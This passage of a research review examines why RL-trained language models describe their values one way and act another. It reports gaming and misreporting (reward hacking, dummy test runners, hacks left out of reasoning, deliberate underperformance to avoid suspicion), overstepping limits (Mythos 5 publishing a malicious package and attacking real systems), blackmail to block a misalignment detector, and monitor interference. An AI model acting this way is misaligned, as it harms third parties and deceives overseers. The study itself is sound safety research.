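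Two other experiments, which Khursheed and colleagues summarise, suggest that the pattern also occurs in other set-ups. Howe and Carroll (2025) used RL to train a behaviour, then put a constitution forbidding it in the prompt. Their models also reasoned their way around the text. Colognese and Ward (2026) used SFT alone to give models a character that approved of cheating, opposed it or was neutral, and then rewarded hacking. Models with the anti-cheating character that learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their hacks out of their reasoning. The title of the write-up, *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, indicates that such a character can also offer some protection.

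### A reward for gaming tests

The second opposing reward resembles the case of the invented coding model. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b and two of the character-trained models as programming agents in environments that reward cheating. In some, the model had to rebuild part of a software library without using the original, which was still installed. In others, it could see the test cases for an olympiad problem and sometimes edit them. Training lasted 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts per task.

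The team measured cheating with new tasks whose tests contradict the description, so no honest solution can pass. The model was instructed to stop if it found a flawed test. On the shorter of two sets of problems, RL raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38%. After the same RL, the model with assigned rules cheated 52% of the time and the model with the loyalty version 13%.

The team sees no reliable difference between the two constitutions, despite the large gap between those two figures, because repeat runs varied so much. The first figure comes from only two runs because a third produced a model that mostly stopped writing its reasoning. The results show that character training fails to prevent cheating, but not whether it sometimes reduces cheating.

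Ordinary training on code does not have this effect. After RL on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, the two character-trained models cheated on the short problems only 0.5% and 6.4% of the time, and they cheated less than before on the tasks from real projects.

Outside programming, more of the character survived. One test consists mostly of writing tasks whose prompts reveal a crude scoring method, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful". After the same RL that rewarded cheating in code, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model.

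In another variant, the team kept teaching the constitution while rewarding the hacks. About a quarter of the text in each step came from conversations about the rules, including the rule against gaming a metric, and the constitution judge scored the answers. The models still cheated in code as much as before. On the two writing tasks, they cheated 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% on both when the extra conversations were ordinary chat. The same run can therefore improve a model's conduct in conversation and worsen it in code. This resembles the gap in the hypothesis, but a separate reward maintained the good conduct in conversation, so the result can be explained without assuming that the old description survives by itself.

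The researchers also had three Claude models read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. On tasks from real projects, these monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The difference nearly vanished on the 70 tasks where every model had cheated, so the character-trained models mostly seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, rather than to have become better at hiding it. Without access to the reasoning, the smallest monitor caught 61% of the character-trained models' hacks on the short problems and 86% of the original model's.

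### Stated preferences that nobody opposed

The two marker rules best show what the models said about their values after opposing RL, because the team measured them with direct questions such as "Which company do you prefer, IBM or Fujitsu?" No opposing reward penalised the pro-America answer or the favoured cheese.

The preference for America weakened anyway. Before RL on ordinary bug-fixing, both models almost always chose the American company. Afterward, the model with assigned rules chose it 59.5% of the time and the model with the loyalty version 77.0%. In the runs with harmless mathematics problems, the final rate ranged from 18.8% to 89.0%, while the cheese preference stayed between 90.0% and 99.7%.

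Even the cheese preference depended on the run. After reward-hacking RL, one model with assigned rules chose the listed cheese in 359 of 360 questions, while another, trained from the same starting point by the same recipe, chose it only 46.4% of the time. In a published example of its reasoning, the first model refers to the rule on cheeses and correctly states that it likes American cheese and dislikes Stilton.

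These results count against a strong form of the hypothesis, that RL changes a model's statements about its values only when it rewards different ones. But a model that recommends Fujitsu may still be able to state that its constitution favours America, since choosing a company is a different task from describing a rule. The team asked the models to explain their choices before opposing RL but doesn't report any explanations from afterwards.

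Every stage of this work used a low-rank adapter of rank 32, and the researchers did not measure how many weights changed. An adapter like this can change nearly every weight in the matrices it applies to, at least before rounding, so the results don't show what a sparse update would do.

### A belief that did not steer later training

In the experiments so far, the reward contradicted the character. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a model a belief that agreed with the later reward and found a different kind of failure.

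Jose and Stastny wanted to prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow when RL teaches a model to hack its tests. Inoculation reduces this misalignment by presenting hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. They asked whether documents could convey the same message in advance, which would help when a developer doesn't control the prompts used in later training.

They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair flaws in their tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text. Then they trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The instructions described two hacks: ending the program before any test could fail and hard-coding the expected answers. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did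 so nearly every time.

Before that RL, the document-trained model had passed every test of belief. It gave the implanted view when answering multiple-choice and open questions, relied on it in practical tasks, and held to it more often than the original model when another model argued against it over four turns. It often kept the view even when told in its instructions that it had just been fine-tuned on something false. It also judged hacked programs more favourably than the original model.

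The detailed results of those tests compare the original Llama with the document-trained model before RL, and the paper describes the hacked programs as ones on which the model "will be trained". The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model believed, or claimed to believe, after RL. A caption in the paper could suggest otherwise, because it describes the model after RL as broadly misaligned "despite endorsing the inserted framing in self-report".

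After RL, the researchers scored each model's misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for harmful or deceptive behaviour, and two came from staged dilemmas. The four document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five models that had learned to hack without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models inoculated in the prompt scored much lower than both groups, with scores similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

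Part of the difference appeared before RL. In one dilemma, where the model can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment, the documents alone raised the rate of misaligned responses from about zero to about 90%. The table does not include this dilemma.

| | Before RL | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Document-trained model | 0.298 | 0.432 |

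RL raised the score about four times as much with the documents (0.134) as without them (0.033). When the document-trained model went through RL on problems with sound tests, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came with learning to hack.

Jose and Stastny suggest that pre-training had already linked hacking with bad character, and that the documents either were too weak to break this link or even strengthened it. To test whether documents can steer RL at all, they wrote another 19,000 documents linking hacking with consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. The original model did not link the two. After RL taught the document-trained model to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements significantly more often. The documents alone and RL alone each had little effect.

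So documents may be able to create a new link but not remove an old one. The two sets of documents also differed in subject and size, and the researchers say they have not identified why the results differed. They tested one model in one RL environment. They suggest that using more documents, or training all the weights instead of adapters, might work better. They trained on the documents with a rank-64 adapter and did not measure update sparsity.

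The documents approved of hacking, so the document-trained model's hacking was consistent with its professed belief. But that belief didn't keep the hacking from spreading into other bad behaviour. A developer who had relied on what the model said before RL would have predicted the wrong result.

### When later training does not reward the opposite

A trained character can survive RL, at least when the reward favours behaviour that fits the character. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and trained them all in RL environments that reward harmless behaviour. Three versions had first learned from documents about the constitution, and two of those had also learned from high-quality conversations about harmlessness or about the model's values. The fourth had only general training on conversations and agent tasks.

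The advantage from the documents and the conversations lasted throughout RL. It appeared in staged dilemmas, a broader automated assessment, and questions about the constitution. The experiment thus measured both what the models said and what they did during RL, and both improved. But the reward supported the character, so it gave the models no incentive to act differently from what they said. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage hacking. In their main text, they don't report any measurement of update sparsity or specify whether they trained all the weights or only adapters.

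RL on mathematics and code neither supports nor opposes a character directly, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further RL for capabilities. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles about AIs that behave well, trained another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without safety training.

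After RL, the copy trained on documents about good AIs still chose the better action most often on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs chose it least often, as expected. In more varied conversations, these two copies mostly scored alike, and both did as well as or better than the untouched copy. On agentic tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

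The documents still influenced answers about what an AI should do in a fictional scenario, but not behaviour in realistic tasks. This resembles the hypothesised gap, but the documents may never have affected behaviour in those tasks, in which case RL had nothing there to erase. The conversation tests also included 150 questions about the model's own goals, behaviour and preferences, and even on these the two document-trained copies scored about the same. What the documents taught carried over to the models' descriptions of themselves no better than to most of their behaviour. OpenAI doesn't state whether it trained full weights or adapters, and it did not measure update sparsity.

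The documents in that study were stories about AIs in general, whereas Anthropic's described Claude's constitution. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Constitutional midtraining*, by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), as further evidence that documents about a model's constitution shape how it generalises from later training. But they also cite *Stress-testing alignment midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), which found that a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of such early training.

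A character taught by RL itself may be harder to remove. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with difficult conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary RL data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. The other 95% of its training, which took place at the same time, did not cancel the effect.

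The model also cheated less on programming tests and did better on questions about alignment when the conversations came only from health care. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, with good behaviour in one field spreading to others.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested persistence by fine-tuning models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the beneficial training worsened less than the comparison model and resisted harmful instructions better. The researchers say further work is needed to find out why. Bad medical examples are a different kind of pressure from an opposing reward, so the result doesn't show that the same model would resist learning to game faulty tests.

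## Do sparse updates explain the gap?

Most experiments that found a gap between what a model says and what it does didn't measure how many weights changed, so sparse updates are only one candidate explanation. RL might teach a separate policy for certain situations, or the model might consult its rules and then find reasons not to follow them. Its self-description might have been generic from the start, or deliberately false. A security incident in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart in a real model.

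### A package that was "NOT okay"

Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model came across a document telling the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

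According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026 and it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

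In July, Anthropic described this and two similar incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September, after more tests, Anthropic withdrew that view and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the outputs as real in only 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little uneven, because the copies had to say whether the outputs were real, while the original model could ignore the question and did so in 27% of its actions. But in the other 72%, it described the outputs as part of the simulation.

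The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on the PyPI plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to almost zero, then jumped to about 40% after the software replaced the long transcript with a summary. No weights changed during the run, so the context alone must have changed these answers. A sparse update could have helped produce a model that reacts this way, but it can't explain why the answers changed within the run.

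The model's statements about its situation also had little effect on its actions. Just before it committed to the plan, the researchers added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of reasoning that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

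*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the same model tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. Stating in the summary that the target was a real person did not lower the attack rate. This differs from Anthropic's result with the explicit line, perhaps because that line concerned a host rather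 than a person and came from a tool rather than a summary.

These questions test how the model judges an action, not how it predicts its own behaviour. Anthropic came closer to testing a prediction when it asked an unreleased research model from another of the incidents whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Because the prediction applied only if the model knew the target was real, continuing on the grounds that the target was simulated did not contradict it.

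### A separate policy for certain situations

Betley's essay *RL creates split personas* uses the PyPI incident as an example of context-dependent behaviour. On this account, RL teaches a model which persona earns reward in a given context, and a persona includes beliefs as well as values. Suppose that in some training environments hacking real systems earns a reward, honest work rarely does, and nothing penalises the hacking. Stopping because a system looks real then gains the model nothing, so RL will favour reasoning that concludes everything is simulated. The model can still judge the same evidence sensibly when shown it outside a task, which would fit the difference between 79% and 1%.

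The best experimental support comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on varied coding environments with tests a model could cheat. Unlike the researchers in several earlier studies, they never told the models about the hacks beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. In some tasks it replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks, mainly those resembling the training tasks.

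Yudelson and Ivanov found no sign of a change in the models' answers to questions about their character, their goals and whether reward hacking is bad. On six tests of misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, scores stayed around zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. So the models' answers about their values still fitted their behaviour in most situations, and only their behaviour on hackable tasks had changed. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a new disposition.

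The same two models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on the kind of data used in *Emergent Misalignment*. RL usually changes fewer weights than SFT, so this contrast could support the sparse-update explanation, but the training examples also differed. In their evaluations, Yudelson and Ivanov did not ask the models how often they would cheat.

In a related study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used adapters to try to reproduce a result from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had found there that models that learned to hack their coding tests became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. The open models in the new study all learned to hack in at least some set-ups, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers to 2.1% of open-ended questions and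 1.5% of questions about alignment, but its misalignment rate was 25% in a scenario that tests whether a model will frame a colleague.

That result fits a difference between answering questions and carrying out tasks, but framing a colleague is not a coding task. If the explanation allows RL on code to affect this scenario but not another, it can fit almost any pattern after the fact. Researchers could test it only by saying in advance which situations count as similar to the training.

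Anthropic's training records also count against a simple version of this explanation. Betley predicts that more RL in hackable environments will make a model more likely to conclude that it is in a simulation. But in certain computer-use tasks, the share of training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on these grounds fell from about 0.65% early in RL to 0.14% late in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning also fell, from 3.4% to 2.0% of all its episodes. However, these rates are averages over a mixture of environments, so a habit could grow in a few of them while the overall rate falls.

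Betley also suggests that no amount of alignment training may be enough while other RL environments reward bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that such training at least helps. On a test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's RL averaged about 5.2. The finished model averaged 4.1, while a copy trained from the same checkpoint with more alignment environments averaged 2.8. Some of those environments reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's training and now thinks that was a mistake.

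### One disposition to please the grader

RL might instead give a model the single aim of doing whatever its grader rewards. The gap would then appear because different graders reward different things. A model might predict that passing tests would earn reward on a coding task, and that a reassuring answer would earn it on a question about values.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite messages. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. The researchers repeated this at two points in an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

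| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model depended much more on what it believed about the grader. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

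Betley doubts that this covers every case. If RL taught a model to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contained the word "banana", he doesn't think the model would need to imagine a grader who likes such answers. He also speculates, at about 30% confidence, that talk of graders in a model's reasoning is often just a convenient excuse. The o3 experiment is hard to explain that way, because the model acted differently when its belief was changed.

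Yudelson and Ivanov's models behaved less as if they had a general drive to please graders. They often missed easy exploits in unfamiliar environments and stopped after trying one idea, although this could reflect limited ability rather than the lack of such a drive. The two views may also be compatible, because Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular kind of input. RL could therefore make a model attend to graders when it writes code but not in ordinary chat.

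### Excuses, generic answers and lies

Motivated reasoning would create a gap if RL strengthened whichever reading of a rule permits the rewarded action. The clearest experimental case is the character-trained models that argued their rules away in 92% of harmful answers, and the PyPI incident looks similar. Betley predicts that stronger character training will produce more motivated reasoning, because it makes excuses easier to learn than open wrongdoing.

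It is less clear whether the justification causes the behaviour. It apparently did in Anthropic's research model, which backed off in every run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. The model backed off in 14% of runs with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that the environment was simulated. In Mythos 5, however, making the evidence more realistic changed the reasoning much more than the actions.

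Some models hack without giving an excuse, such as reading a rule so narrowly that it no longer applies. When Yudelson and Ivanov warned in the training prompts that hacking is a sign of a broken, misaligned model, hacking dropped temporarily, but the models then resumed it without mentioning the warnings. Golechha and colleagues found that with a strong KL penalty, a model more often learned to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt.

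A simpler possibility is that the self-description was generic, as models' reports about themselves often are, and never governed the behaviour. Almost any assistant would say that publishing malware is wrong, whatever RL had taught it to do. This can't be the whole explanation for models trained to have an unusual character, such as those that preferred Colby to Stilton and cited their constitution as the reason.

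A model might also have accurate information about its own behaviour but misreport it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic document describing a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

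But Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide its actions or knew its reasoning was misleading. In 44 of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, tools that translate its internal activations into text showed a signal meaning "this is real". Anthropic treats this result as only weakly suggestive because the tools' output is sometimes false. Another case looks more like carelessness than lying. In a different exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and claimed in 75% of answers to have authorisation. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

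### Does a gap need a sparse update?

Sparsity isn't necessary for a gap if one also appears after training that isn't sparse. The models that argued their rules away and the one that framed a colleague were trained with adapters, which usually make dense changes, though nobody measured sparsity in those runs. Gaps also appeared after SFT, for instance in models that called themselves almost harmless after realignment but still gave many harmful answers.

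Sparsity might still make a gap more likely, though a simple calculation suggests that the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose every weight affects the model's description of itself equally strongly, but in a random direction. An update then changes the description by a typical amount that depends only on the update's total size,

√(Δθ₁² + Δθ₂² + … + Δθₙ²)

and it makes no difference whether that total comes from a thousand weights or a billion. RL may well preserve descriptions because its updates are small in total, but that is a different explanation.

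The number of changed weights matters if a model's description of its character depends on very few weights. If it depended on ten, a random update to 1% of the network would leave all ten unchanged about 90% of the time, while an update to 30% would do so only about 3% of the time. If it depended on a thousand, even the 1% update would almost certainly change some of them. Even the small subsets that carried simple skills in RoBERTa contained thousands of weights.

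Sparsity could also accompany a gap without causing it, since training on text close to the model's own tends to produce both sparse updates and less forgetting. A sparse update would then still be a useful warning sign of a gap.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what they predict for the invented coding model, which games 60% of faulty tests after RL but forecasts almost none.

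| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Sparse update | At the same rate of gaming, the forecast is worse when training has changed fewer weights |
| Separate policy | Asked in the middle of a coding task, the model describes itself differently from how it does in chat |
| Pleasing the grader | Documents stating that graders reward candid admissions raise the forecast, without any training on code |
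| Motivated reasoning | Gaming falls sharply when the instructions rule out the model's usual excuse |
| Generic description | Models with quite different training give the same forecast |
| Deliberate misreport | The forecast rises when the model has reason to think that admitting to gaming is safe |

More than one prediction could turn out true, since a model might have a separate policy for coding and also justify it with excuses.

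The most direct experiment on sparsity would compare kinds of training that change behaviour by the same amount. Researchers could take one character-trained model and raise the rate at which it games faulty tests from 2% to 60% in three ways: by RL, by SFT on the model's own gamed programs, and by SFT on another model's. At regular intervals they would ask each copy how many of 100 such tests it would game. The questions would need to describe the same faulty tests that the researchers use to measure behaviour. Otherwise, a model could answer correctly about tests in general and appear to be wrong.

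Suppose both copies game 60% of tests, but the RL copy forecasts 5% and the copy trained on another model's programs forecasts 40%. Their gaps are 55 and 20 percentage points, as the sparse-update explanation predicts. But the RL copy also trained on text closer to its own, which could explain the difference instead. Changing the optimizer would help to separate these explanations, since AdamW visibly changes far more weights than plain SGD. If RL copies trained with each optimizer both gamed 60% of tests and forecast 5%, the number of changed weights would not explain the gap.

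Developers could test whether the RL update changes a model's behaviour without changing its self-description by adding the update to a different model. Adding it to the starting model would only recreate the RL-trained one. They could teach two copies of a model opposite rules, one forbidding test gaming and one permitting it, train the first by RL, and add the resulting weight changes to the second. If the second copy then games more tests but still describes its own rule and predicts its old rate of gaming, the update has changed only its behaviour. The second copy would need to have a low rate of gaming beforehand, despite its permissive rule, to leave room for an increase.

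Researchers could also learn from copying only part of the change, but they should choose that part in advance. A search through billions of weights could probably find some set that affects only gaming, even if the full RL update affects more than gaming.

Gradients allow a test of the claim that RL spares the weights behind the description. For a statement such as "I would game about sixty of them", let gᵢ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to weight i. The share of that gradient on the weights RL changed is

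share = (sum of gᵢ² over changed weights) / (sum of gᵢ² over all weights)

If RL changed 20% of the weights and the share is also about 20%, RL hasn't left alone the weights that matter for the statement. A share of 2% would support the claim. The dot product of the gradient and the update could be close to zero even when the share is large. The description would then survive because RL moved the weights in directions unrelated to it, as the separate-policy explanation predicts, rather than because RL left the relevant weights alone.

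Both measures describe small changes best. For a full RL run, researchers could save the model every few steps, calculate the dot product for each interval and add up the results. They could then compare the total with the observed change in the statement's probability. A large mismatch would mean the intervals were too long for the estimate to be reliable.
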